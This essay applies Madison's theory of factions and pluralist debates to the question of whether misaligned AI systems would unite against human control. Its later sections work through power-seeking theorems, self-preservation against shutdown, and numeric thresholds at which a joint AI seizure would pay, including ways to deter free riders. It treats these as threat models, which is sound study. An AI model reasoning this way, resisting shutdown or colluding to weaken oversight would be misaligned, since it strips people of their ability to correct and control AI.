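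Manley went further, arguing that pluralists could admit that groups were unequal, but their theory still required a rough balance among them. If business was as privileged as Lindblom and Dahl now said, that balance did not exist, and Marx's division between owners and workers explained American politics better. Lindblom and Dahl had also blamed the public, writing that Americans suffered from an "irrational commitment" to private ownership. Manley replied that neither major party had ever offered voters a choice between capitalism and socialism.

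This is a strong objection to any theory that infers balance from the number of groups, but Manley's alternative is harder to test than he suggests. He allows that governments may regulate or even expropriate individual capitalists when their conduct endangers the whole system, so business victories and defeats both confirm his theory. The absence of socialism from the American agenda is also ambiguous, since the cause could be business power or voters' own preference for private ownership. Comparison with other countries helps a little. Britain's Labour Party won the 1945 election on a programme that included nationalising the coal mines and railways, and then carried it out, so a democracy can put ownership on the agenda.

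### How Dahl and Lindblom responded

Dahl and Lindblom replied to Manley's article in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. In *Comment on Manley* (1983), Dahl cited studies of worker-managed firms in Yugoslavia and of the Mondragón cooperatives in Spain, along with Leszek Kolakowski's history of Marxism. Manley answered both in *Pluralism and Class* (1983).

In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) complained that hostile critics had created much of what people called pluralist theory by combining straw men with inferences from writers who disagreed with one another. He said that probably no competent theorist would find the resulting theory plausible. In 1953, he and Lindblom had claimed only that polyarchy needs a variety of organisations with considerable independence from each other. He had also dismissed as absurd the idea that pluralists thought every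 interest equally able to defend itself.

That defence fits Dahl's own definition, which does not require equality. But it makes pluralism a much weaker safeguard. A country could meet the definition by having thousands of independent organisations, even if a few of them won whenever the outcome mattered to them.

Dahl conceded a good deal. In a 1965 essay that Krouse quotes, Dahl already doubted that a democrat could be satisfied with the American system merely because it was not an oligarchy. Manley reports that in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) Dahl listed four defects of pluralist systems: independent organisations may stabilise injustice, deform citizens' sense of the common good, distort the public agenda and take over functions that belong to the public. The third is close to what Bachrach and Baratz had argued twenty years earlier.

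He also came to see the large corporation as a kind of government, since it makes decisions that people must obey. He asked why those people should not control it, as citizens control a city. He added that if a right to property comes from labour, employees have a better claim to a company than its shareholders. He noted that private owners held most of the means of production in every existing polyarchy, but thought a decentralised socialist economy could be just as pluralist. Manley was unimpressed, because Dahl and Lindblom still expected reform to come in small steps from the institutions they considered defective.

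### Rivals with one interest in common

Lindblom's argument about business applies to any set of rivals whose competition depends on something they all want to keep. Two sugar companies may compete for every contract and still both oppose a law letting the government seize sugar mills. Two political parties that agree on nothing else may both resist a change that would make it easier for new parties to win seats. In each case the rivals really do compete, but not over the arrangement that protects them all.

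A record of disagreements is weak evidence that rivals will not unite. Suppose ten companies take sides on nineteen issues, and each issue splits them five against five at random. Any two companies will be on the same side about 44% of the time. All ten then agree on a twentieth issue, which threatens them all. Including it raises the average agreement between two companies only to 47%, so an observer looking at the average would still conclude that the companies usually disagree. If the companies are powerful enough to keep the twentieth issue from coming to a vote, the record will contain only the other nineteen. The same would be true of AI systems that compete on ordinary tasks but all have a reason to resist a particular restriction.

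Madison was right to ask, at the Philadelphia convention, what interest the three large states shared that the other states lacked. But the pluralists' critics would distrust part of his evidence, the states' voting record in Congress, because that record covered only questions that someone had raised.

This kind of unity depends on a threat that affects all the rivals in much the same way, and a government can often design one that affects them unequally. Large firms may welcome safety rules that their small competitors can't afford to follow, and domestic firms may support restrictions on foreign ones. A sugar company that expects to keep its own mills might even favour the government seizing its competitors' mills. Rivals will stay united only if each believes that it can't get an exemption or that an exemption wouldn't last.

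## Does the historical record support Madison?

Madison claimed that majorities oppress minorities less often in large republics than in small ones. Nobody can rerun American history with thirteen separate republics, so the evidence has to come from comparing countries, comparing the union with its own states, and examining a few episodes in which a majority had the chance to abuse its power.

### Small democracies and large ones

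Almost fifty years after his first critique, Dahl concluded in *James Madison* (2005) that experience had contradicted the idea that greater size reduces the danger of faction. He thought the small democracies of the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand were no more faction-ridden than large ones.

These countries show that a republic can be small and still govern itself decently. They are weaker evidence about what usually happens, because there are few of them, all are rich, and a small republic that factions had destroyed wouldn't appear on a list of successful democracies. Their majorities also haven't always respected minorities. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets, and for about a century Norwegian governments pressed the Sami, an indigenous people, to give up their language. But large democracies have done similar things, so these episodes don't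 confirm Madison's prediction that small ones would be worse.

Gerring and Zarecki (2011), in *Size and Democracy, Revisited*, come closer to agreeing with Madison. They argue that over the past two centuries, larger populations have made it harder for one faction to monopolise power. When they wrote, all of the twelve most populous countries except China held multi-party elections. Among the twelve smallest countries that are not islands, the rulers of Equatorial Guinea, Bahrain, Djibouti and Swaziland still refused openly contested elections. Gerring and Zarecki admit that this comparison covers a single point in time and has many possible confounders. Leaving out islands also helps their case, since many tiny island states are stable democracies.

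They also measure competition for office. A party can win a fair election and then oppress the people who voted against it, so their evidence bears more on seizures of power than on the lawful oppression that worried Madison. The same is true of *A general theory of power concentration* (2018), which finds that populous countries tend to divide authority among more institutions. The paper attributes this partly to distrust, which leads groups to insist that nobody hold too much power. In Madison's account, distrust instead hinders conspirators.

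### Do larger countries contain more interests?

In *Size and Democracy* (1973), Dahl and the political scientist Edward Tufte examined an earlier step in Madison's argument, that larger societies are more diverse. They expected this to hold both for the categories people belong to, such as ethnic or religious groups, and for their attitudes. They had too little data to measure attitudes, so their own figures covered only categories.

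Anckar (1999), in *Homogeneity and Smallness*, tested both expectations by comparing 43 states of fewer than a million people with several groups of larger states. He used an index that rises from 0 towards 1 as a population divides into more groups of more equal size. Size made little difference to ethnic or religious diversity. Ethnic diversity was high in both tiny Micronesia (0.75) and much larger Kenya (0.90), and low in both Iceland (0.08) and Bangladesh (0.05).

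As a rough measure of attitudes, Anckar counted political parties in countries that let people form them freely, and found far more in large countries than in small ones. Among countries with plurality or majority elections, the smallest states averaged 5.1 parties and the large ones 27.0. With proportional or mixed systems the averages were 8.1 and 26.2, so the voting system doesn't explain the difference. But he counted every party, however small, and a country with 27 parties may have only two or three that matter in forming a majority.

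Later work contradicts half of this. In *Cohesion* (2020), Gerring and Veenendaal compared several measures of ethnic and linguistic diversity with population and found a strong relationship. The results may differ because Anckar compared averages for a few size bands, while Gerring and Veenendaal fitted a trend across countries. Dahl said in 1984 that diversity tends to grow with size, but that this connection was "less clearcut" than some other effects of scale. Madison wrote only that a smaller society would "probably" contain fewer parties and interests, which still seems about right.

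Veenendaal (2013), in *Politics and democracy in microstates*, reports that Dahl and Tufte also used data from Swedish and Dutch communities and Swiss cantons to test several expectations about how people disagree in small places, and that most held. They had expected weaker political competition and fewer conflicts between groups, but also that any conflict would be more personal, more explosive and more likely to split the whole community. They concluded that a dissenter in a small society has trouble finding allies, or any organisation that doesn't share the dominant view.

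This finding supports Madison's argument in a way he didn't anticipate. He feared that a large territory would keep victims from uniting, but a victim in a village may have nobody to unite with. However, citizens of a large society have less contact with their leaders and less reason to think that taking part will change anything. Dahl and Tufte found no single size that was best in both respects.

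### Slavery and the Civil War

Dahl's other historical objection was that enlarging the republic had joined slave states and free states under one government, and that their conflict ended in civil war. The union had many interests, including cotton, grain, shipping and iron. For decades its national parties also had supporters in both regions, and their leaders mostly tried to keep slavery out of national politics. In the 1850s one of those parties, the Whigs, collapsed, and the new Republican Party drew nearly all its support from the free states. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40% of the vote, almost none of it from slave states, and before he took office seven Southern states announced that they were leaving the union.

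The number of interests didn't prevent this, because one division came to matter more than all the others. The republican principle also failed. Slaveholders were a minority who lost an election, and the majority could enforce the result only by fighting a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

Slavery was not simply a case of majority tyranny, since most people in South Carolina and Mississippi were enslaved in 1860 but could not vote. The Constitution made this worse by counting three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, which gave their owners' states extra power. Dahl points out that Madison actively supported this provision, and that his idea of basic rights left out women, African Americans and American Indians, who together were more than half of all adults. Madison's argument relies on competing interests to prevent tyranny, so it protects only people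 whose interests are counted.

The Civil War can't show that smaller republics would have done better. A separate Southern republic would have had slavery without a Northern majority to oppose it. Gerring and Zarecki conjecture that if the union had failed, or had kept the weak government of the Articles of Confederation, its territory would have ended up less democratic overall. Dahl's objection also depends on a conjecture, that the states would have had less to fight about if they had stayed apart. The union gave North and South a government to fight over, but it also gave the North the means to abolish slavery throughout the country.

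One war also can't show whether large countries are more prone to civil wars in general. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Civil Conflict*, used battle deaths from 1946 to 2009 and found that conflict increases with population up to a point and then decreases. They suggest that cohesion falls quickly as population grows, while the state's power to deter rebels keeps growing. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that the average link between population and civil war disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for the year, except in sub-Saharan Africa. We can't infer much about the United States in 1861 from either result.

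### The parties Madison did not expect

National parties formed within a decade of *Federalist 10*, and Madison helped found one. In the early 1790s he led congressional opposition to Hamilton's financial programme, which he thought favoured speculators and the rich. He and Jefferson organised their supporters as the Republican Party (not the later party of Lincoln). Hamilton's allies became the Federalists, and by 1796 the two parties were contesting the presidency.

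A party removes much of the difficulty that Madison expected a scattered majority to face. Voters in Georgia and New Hampshire don't have to discover one another's opinions if the same party runs candidates in both states. The early parties did this with letters, newspapers and horses, so distance was a weaker obstacle to a voting majority than Madison had supposed.

In 1798 the Federalist majority in Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, by 44 votes to 41 in the House. Prosecutors used the law against Republican newspaper editors. The Republicans won the elections of 1800, and the law expired the following March. A large republic had therefore allowed an oppressive law within eleven years of Madison's essay, and an organised party had provided the coordination he thought size might prevent. It is less clear whether most citizens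 ever wanted the law. If they didn't, this was a case of rulers abusing the people, which Madison treated as a separate danger.

According to Dahl, as Madison came to fear minorities more than majorities, he concluded that the majority needed its own party to protect its rights. He also worried less about attacks on property, because he thought most American citizens could own some.

In 1833, after South Carolina had tried to nullify a federal tariff, Madison wrote a long letter defending majority rule. According to an essay in the journal Starting Points, he never sent the letter, and its argument is consistent with *The Federalist*. Constituting America's *Principle of Decision Making by the Majority Within a Constitutional Framework* quotes a passage that supports this reading, where he says the framers believed that majorities abuse power less in larger communities than in smaller ones.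 Levine's *James Madison in favor of majority rule* quotes his closing theses that no government is perfect, that the will of the majority is the vital principle of a republic, and that anyone who can't trust a majority where interests are varied can't trust one anywhere, because varied interests exist everywhere.

Madison seems to have changed his mind about who threatened whom, but not about the benefits of a large republic. His later confidence is not independent evidence for the theory, because by 1833 he was defending the union against people who wanted to weaken it, and he argued mainly that every alternative to majority rule was worse.

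### Rival churches

Madison's favourite example, religion, has held up better than most of his theory. Congress has never established a church, and the clearest evidence that variety helped comes from the states. In 1784 Patrick Henry proposed a Virginia tax to pay Christian teachers. Baptists, Presbyterians and others petitioned against it, the legislature dropped it, and in January 1786 Virginia passed Jefferson's statute for religious freedom. Where Congregationalists dominated, public support for churches lasted longer, until 1818 in Connecticut and 1833 in Massachusetts.

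Madison trusted the variety of sects more than written guarantees. In an October 1788 letter, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Madison on “Parchment Barriers” and the defence of liberty II (1788)*, he complained that "overbearing majorities in every State" had repeatedly violated bills of rights, including Virginia's.

Comparing three states can't separate the effect of the number of sects from other causes. Virginia also had Madison and Jefferson, who campaigned for religious freedom on principle. And if the number of sects did make the difference, Virginia had enough of them without the rest of the union.

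The country's variety of religious sects gave little protection to a sect that the others disliked. Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862, mainly because of the Mormons in Utah, and in 1887 it dissolved the Mormon church as a legal corporation and ordered the seizure of much of its property. The church gave up plural marriage three years later. Members of Congress belonged to many competing churches, but they still agreed about the Mormons. Some readers will think Congress was right to ban polygamy, but the seizure of church property is harder to defend.

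Another national majority came close to changing the Constitution. In 1876 the House voted 180 to 7 for an amendment to bar public money from schools under the control of religious sects, which many people understood as a measure against Catholics. The Senate voted 28 to 16 in favour, short of the two thirds an amendment needs. The Constitution's two-thirds rule stopped this majority after the variety of sects had failed to keep it from forming. Many states put similar rules in their own constitutions.

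### Local domination and segregation

The political scientist Grant McConnell revived the case against small constituencies in *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966). He argued that local control, which reformers often defend as more democratic, tends to give power to a local elite. A small constituency contains few interests, its politics are informal, and people who object have few places to take their objections. One of his examples was public grazing land in the West. From the 1930s, ranchers who used the land elected local boards to advise federal officials on grazing permits, and the officials usually took the advice. The rest of the public also owned the land but had little influence on how the ranchers shared it out.

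Research on very small countries describes something similar. Gerring and Zarecki quote the economist Arthur Lewis on islands of 50,000 or 100,000 people under a single party, where everybody depends on the government for something and "most are reluctant to offend it". Civil servants, the police, trade unions and newspapers have reasons to keep quiet. Gerring and Veenendaal's *Population and Politics* finds that power is generally more concentrated in smaller places, including those within the United States. However, McConnell's elites are often minorities, so his argument supports Madison's preference for large constituencies more than Madison's fear of majorities.

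Racial segregation is the most important test. In his 1787 letter to Jefferson, Madison asked why private rights would be safer under the national government than under the states, since majorities ultimately decide in both. State and national majorities eventually reached different decisions on segregation.

After federal troops stopped protecting the South's Reconstruction governments in 1877, Southern states separated Black and white citizens by law and stopped most Black citizens from voting. Southern legislators answered to a majority of the people they still allowed to vote, but in some states this was hardly majority rule. Most people in Mississippi were Black when the state adopted the constitution that disfranchised Black voters in 1890.

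National institutions eventually ended this system. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed the House by 290 votes to 130 and the Senate by 73 to 27, and the Voting Rights Act followed a year later. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% by 1967. No Southern state had been close to doing this on its own, so the national majority was more just than the state majorities.

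But 87 years passed between the end of Reconstruction and the Civil Rights Act, and for most of that time the national majority tolerated segregation or took part in it. The Supreme Court approved separate railway carriages in 1896. Southern senators blocked bills against lynching. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration generally refused to insure mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, in the North as well as the South. Most white Northerners had little direct stake in Southern segregation, so they should have made a good jury in Carey's sense, but for decades they didn't take up the issue.

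The size of the country did help in one way that Madison hadn't stressed. About six million Black Southerners moved to other regions between 1910 and 1970. They could vote there, and politicians in Northern cities came to need their support. People in a small independent republic might have had nowhere to go. Gerring and Zarecki also conjecture that the country would have been more democratic if the national government had kept control of the South after the Civil War. On that view, the states' remaining powers delayed the protection a large republic could provide.

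But segregation is only one case, and the national majority has not always protected minorities better than state majorities have. In 1850 Congress required officials and citizens in free states to help recapture people who had escaped from slavery, although several of those states had passed laws to protect them. A person who had escaped to Massachusetts would have been safer if it had been a separate country.

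### Distance when messages are instant

Late in life, Madison observed that steamboats and railways had made communication across the whole union faster than it had once been between remote parts of Virginia. Weiner (2017) quotes the remark in *After Federalist No. 10*, from a defence of majority government that Weiner dates to 1834. Madison welcomed the change, as he had welcomed newspapers and good roads in 1791.

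Weiner thinks the same process has since gone too far. On his reading, *Federalist 10* relies on delay as well as distance. Madison thought passions were intense but brief, so an angry majority might calm down in the weeks it took to exchange letters. Social media can renew the anger before it fades. Members of Congress also see their constituents' reactions at once and feel pressure to act on them. Loyalty to a leader, which Madison expected to be temporary, may then last for years.

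This is an argument from examples, and Weiner concedes that Madison's psychology may have been wrong from the start. The sectional anger of the 1850s lasted a decade, long before social media existed. Experiments suggest that online feeds affect how people feel about their opponents, but only slightly over a short period. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) changed how much hostile political material 1,256 users of X saw over ten days, and the users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to measure the effect of years of ordinary use.

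Two-party polarization is probably a bigger problem for Madison than speed, because it reduces the number of groups that decide separately. In the earlier model, 101 groups each had an independent 40% chance of joining an unjust project, and the project passed about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that 51 of the groups always follow one party and 50 always follow the other, and that each party has a 40% chance of backing the project. The project then passes whenever the larger party backs it, so the risk is 40%, the same as if the country had one group instead of 101.

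American parties are not quite this disciplined, but they can come close. In July 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending law by 218 votes to 214. Every Democrat and only two Republicans voted against it, although Republican members represented farms, suburbs, oil fields and coastal towns in every region of the country. The vote shows that a national majority can hold together across the kind of variety Madison expected to divide it, though it can't show that the law was unjust.

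Polarization and fast communication also make resistance easier. A party with nearly half the seats has money, lawyers and candidates ready to oppose its rival, and it may win the next election. Television pictures of police attacking civil rights marchers in Alabama in 1963 and 1965 helped the marchers win allies far away. The people in most danger are therefore those neither party needs. Black Southerners were in that position for much of the early twentieth century, when most could not vote and Northern politicians of both parties had little to gain by defending them.

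## Would shared instrumental goals make AI systems a common faction?

Misaligned AI systems with different final goals could still have a common motive, because they may need the same things to reach those goals and people may be an obstacle to them all. Judged by their final goals alone, they might look as unlikely to combine as the three large states did to Madison. A system whose goal is to win chess games, for example, gains nothing when another system sells advertising.

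### What instrumental convergence means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system would try to improve itself, keep its goals unchanged, protect itself and acquire resources, even if its makers had wanted only a harmless chess player. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a robot that aims to play good chess should try to keep people from turning it off, because it can't play once it is off. This reasoning doesn't require the robot to fear death or dislike anyone.

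The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition in 2012. Something is a convergent instrumental value if having it would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions that inference and separates three claims:

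- Goal Realization: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people who want money or influence want to rule the world. He argues that warnings about AI often support the first claim and then rely on the third.

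A common faction in Madison's sense requires more than Goal Pursuit but less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Systems that together disabled their monitoring, or took over other people's computers, would violate those people's rights even if humanity later recovered control.

### Do mathematical results support it?

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves among a fixed set of states and receives a reward in each. Suppose the agent can either let people switch it off, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states gives the highest reward. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is better three times in four. The theorem shows more generally that, under certain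 conditions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

Thorstad disputes what people infer from the theorem, because avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, counting states in the same way implies that agents will tend to go there. Either engineers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

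Real systems also don't get their goals at random, because developers choose how to train them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds what he calls the wise fool problem, which is that the theorems model agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. In the later paper, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

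These objections are convincing against anyone who infers from the theorem alone that AI systems will seize power. They are less convincing when a system is already misaligned, which is the case Madison's argument would have to cover. Such a system may understand why an act is wrong and still have no motive to refrain. Thorstad recognises this difference between understanding and motive, but thinks those who predict disaster must show that the motive will be missing. The refusal he reports is also weak evidence of how a system would act if it had something to gain and the power to take it.

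Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. When one position clearly offers more power than another, he proves, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it than to choose the other. But often neither position is clearly more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can choose between two positions:

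- Position A lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each.
- Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each.

An agent that finds every outcome acceptable except one will choose A, because A guarantees that it can avoid that one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose B. Misaligned systems may therefore want different kinds of power.

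Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for such power. This supports Madison as long as each system acts alone. A coalition might still achieve nearly absolute power, but its members would have to share it.

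### Which goals could systems share?

With several agents, the effect of a convergent goal depends on whether one system's success leaves less for the others. Computing power and money are rival goods, because a chip doing one system's work can't do another's at the same time. Two systems that each want every chip in the world are in conflict because they share that goal. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent willingly drains resources from any region of the universe it doesn't care about. If a second agent cared only about the regions the first ignored, each would want to drain the regions the other cared about.

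An end to human control, on the other hand, would be a joint good. If people lost the power to shut down or retrain AI systems, every system would be free of that power, and one system's freedom wouldn't reduce another's. Rival systems could therefore share an interest in ending human control, much as Lindblom thought competing firms shared an interest in protecting private enterprise.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this interest hardly depends on what a system wants. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will stop a system before it achieves any of its goal, and that otherwise it will achieve all of it. The system can expect to achieve 90% of its goal, whether that goal is proving theorems or planting trees, and it would gain by lowering the chance of being stopped.

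This argument avoids one objection to the theorems, because it doesn't assume that goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires tend to leave less to chance and to preserve those desires. As Clark acknowledges, Gallow did not find a similar tendency towards self-preservation. Clark answers that being shut down too early sets back any goal that takes time to achieve, however common such goals are.

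Clark thinks even a system that correctly understands human welfare could have this interest. It wouldn't want to harm people, but it could make an override less likely without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. The joint motive might therefore extend to systems whose goals look benign.

Clark limits the argument to systems that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction. A system that suspects it is mistaken has a reason to let people stop it. Clark also notes that a system can have an interest in weakening human control without acting on it. If every way of doing so would lose the system more than it gained, complying may be its best option.

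Having many systems also limits how far shared goals would unite them against human control, because that control restrains each system's rivals as well. A weak system that expects a stronger one to take its chips or delete it may prefer that people keep the power to shut both down. Madison recommended a strong national government to the small states for much the same reason.

Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. Ending human control is therefore most attractive to AI systems that expect to be safe from each other afterwards.

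### Would they be allies or rivals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that people could not stay in control by playing superintelligent systems off against one another, because the systems would do better by making a deal among themselves. All of the systems want resources that people hold, and giving people a share would leave less for the systems. Even systems that were hostile to each other could therefore agree to divide what people have, provided they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

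Those who expect an alliance often point to European colonialism. Britain, France and Portugal were rivals for centuries, yet at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they and other powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Germany and the Soviet Union were also hostile to each other, but that did not stop them from dividing Poland between them in 1939, less than two years before they went to war with each other.

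Colonial history also contains evidence for the other side. European powers recruited local allies against each other, and a people's choice of ally could greatly affect its fate. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border, although it had to give up territory to both. The analogy is also imperfect because European armies didn't depend on the people they conquered to build and maintain their weapons, while today's AI systems run on hardware that people manufacture, power and repair. This gives people some leverage, which they will lose if machines take over that work.

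The case for rivalry also starts from differing goals. If misaligned systems have very different goals, each may lose as much from another system's victory as from continued human control. Some systems will probably be only slightly misaligned, and their goals may be closer to people's than to those of more thoroughly misaligned systems. They could therefore side with people, which might force the more misaligned systems to form an opposing coalition.

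In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why they might coordinate. They may share long-term goals, or they may have different goals and make a deal. A deal often reduces what each system can expect to gain, because they have to divide what they win. Anyone who predicts such a deal therefore has to explain why all the necessary systems are misaligned, why the deal is worthwhile for each of them, and why they prefer it to a deal with people that leaves people a real share of power. These requirements make a grand alliance less likely than the colonial analogy suggests, unless the systems already share goals.

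Carlsmith also describes a danger that doesn't depend on an alliance. Suppose one company's system goes rogue, people ask another company's system for help, and the second system then goes rogue for its own reasons. The two systems may even be enemies, but people have lost control of both. This requires the systems to have a common motive, but they don't have to coordinate. The failures would have to come close together, though, because otherwise people could deal with the first before the second began.

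### When would a joint seizure pay?

An example with invented numbers shows what the motive depends on. Suppose AI systems hold 40 of society's 100 units of resources and people hold the other 60. The systems could join together and try to seize everything. The struggle would destroy 10 units, so success would leave them 90 to share equally, while failure would leave them nothing. Each system values resources in proportion to the amount it has.

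With ten systems, each holds 4 units now and would hold 9 after a successful seizure. If the chance of success is *q*, joining is worth 9*q* on average, which is more than 4 when *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. With a thousand systems, each holds 0.04 units and would hold 0.09, so the number of systems cancels out and the threshold is still 44%.

The number of systems can still affect the plan's chance of success. More systems may control more infrastructure, which would help the plan, or may include more that would expose it. But dividing the same 40 units among more systems doesn't make any of them more reluctant to join.

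The amount the systems already hold makes more difference. If they held 60 units, the chance of success would have to exceed 60/90, or 67%. Expecting to fight each other after winning would also raise the required chance. If they held 40 units at the start but expected to destroy 30 of the 90 in a later war with each other, only 60 would remain, and the threshold would again be 67%.

A system may also object to what it would have to do in the attempt, such as lying or stealing. Carlsmith calls this inhibition and considers it separately from a system's satisfaction with its present position, its desire for what it would win and its aversion to failure. If making the attempt were as bad for each system as losing a quarter of its present holding, whether or not the attempt succeeded, the threshold would rise from 44% to 56%.

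If the systems are unequal, they may also disagree about how to divide resources after a seizure. Suppose four systems hold 28, 4, 4 and 4 units. An equal division of 90 would give each of them 22.5, so the largest would be worse off even if the seizure succeeded, while the others would gain from any attempt with more than an 18% chance of success. Dividing the 90 units in proportion to current holdings restores the 44% threshold for all four. But the three smaller systems would prefer an equal division, and they might be able to impose one after the seizure.

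Some systems also won't value resources in proportion to the amount they have. If each of ten systems has 4 units, one whose goal requires at least 8 gets no use from its 4 and might gamble at almost any odds to get more, while one that needs only 4 has no reason to gamble.

Olson's free-rider problem can also arise. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if all ten systems join and 55% if only nine do. If a system that stays out still gets 9 units when the others succeed and keeps its 4 when they fail, it averages 6.75 units by staying out and only 5.4 by joining. Each system would therefore rather leave the risk to the others, even though each would do better if all ten joined than if none did.

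The conspirators could prevent this by refusing to share their winnings with any system that stayed out. A system left with only its 4 units would do better by joining. The conspirators can withhold chips and money, but it would be harder to withhold freedom from human control once people had lost that control. This joint good may give systems a reason to combine, but they may need rival goods, such as chips and money, to reward those that take part.

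### Why might a bargain fail?

People could try to avoid a fight by offering the systems a share. Suppose a seizure has a 60% chance of success, and people would keep the remaining 90 units if it failed. Fighting would then give the systems an expected 54 units and people 36, for a total of 90, whereas peace preserves all 100. Any settlement that gives the systems between 54 and 64 units is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

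Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses this reasoning, which political scientists call the bargaining model of war. If one side has a chance *p* of winning, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, that side should accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*). Its opponent should accept any division that leaves it more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides therefore do better than war if the first side's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Such a deal always exists if war is destructive and both sides agree about *p*. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human abilities, since vastly stronger ones would have little need to bargain.

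War can still break out if the sides disagree about who would win. If the systems put their chance of winning at 60% and people put it at 40%, each side expects 54 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Test scores are weak evidence of military strength, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and both sides may bluff. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile.

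A shift in power can prevent a deal even if both sides know the odds. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but improvements to the AI systems will reduce it to 20% next year. The two sides have 100 units to divide each year, and whoever wins a war this year gets 90 units in each of the two years. Fighting now would give people 162 units on average. If they wait, the systems can demand at least 72 units next year, so people will get at most 100 this year and 28 next year, or 128 in total. The systems would gain by promising people a larger share next year, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. People may therefore attack now, and systems that foresee this may attack before they do.

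Goldstein sees the same problem in bargaining over an off-switch. A system that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, so a lasting compromise is hard to find. Human control is also the issue on which very different systems are most likely to share an interest.

His remaining reason concerns how a war might escalate. Human enemies sometimes respect obvious limits, such as sparing cities or not using poison gas, partly because each side can retaliate in kind. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so both sides would have trouble finding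 limits to respect.

Goldstein mostly treats the AI systems as one side. He answers the objection that they have no government by suggesting that they could hold online polls, pool money or fight as loosely organised rebels. These methods don't explain why systems with different goals would want to act together. Several of his own remedies would help divide the systems, such as building ones that think in very different ways and giving each a strong national identity within a human state. Loyalty to a state would then cut across the division between people and machines.

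He also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they would lose more by disrupting trade. In the earlier illustration, increasing their holdings from 40 units to 60 raised the threshold for a seizure from 44% to 67%. But resources also help systems win. If the extra 20 units raised their chance of success from 40% to 70%, the concession would give them a reason to attack. People would do better to offer things that the systems value but can't easily use in a fight.

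## How alike are today's AI systems, and do they side with one another?

Madison assumed that enlarging a society brings in people who want different things. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of that premise on AI systems by comparing different models' mistakes, answers and preferences, and by checking whether one model would break rules to save another. These are separate matters, because two systems can give similar answers but have different preferences, and even systems with the same preferences may not help each other.

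### Why copies are not separate interests

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Every copy uses the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. If training gave the model a goal its makers didn't intend, every copy has it. In Madison's terms, a million copies of one model are therefore a single interest.

Copies of the same AI system can still oppose each other. One may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, although people assigned these tasks and the copies may share a deeper goal. Whether that goal leads them to cooperate depends on what it is. Copies can work together if they all aim to make a certain company dominate its market, but they become rivals if each aims to keep itself switched on and there is room for only one.

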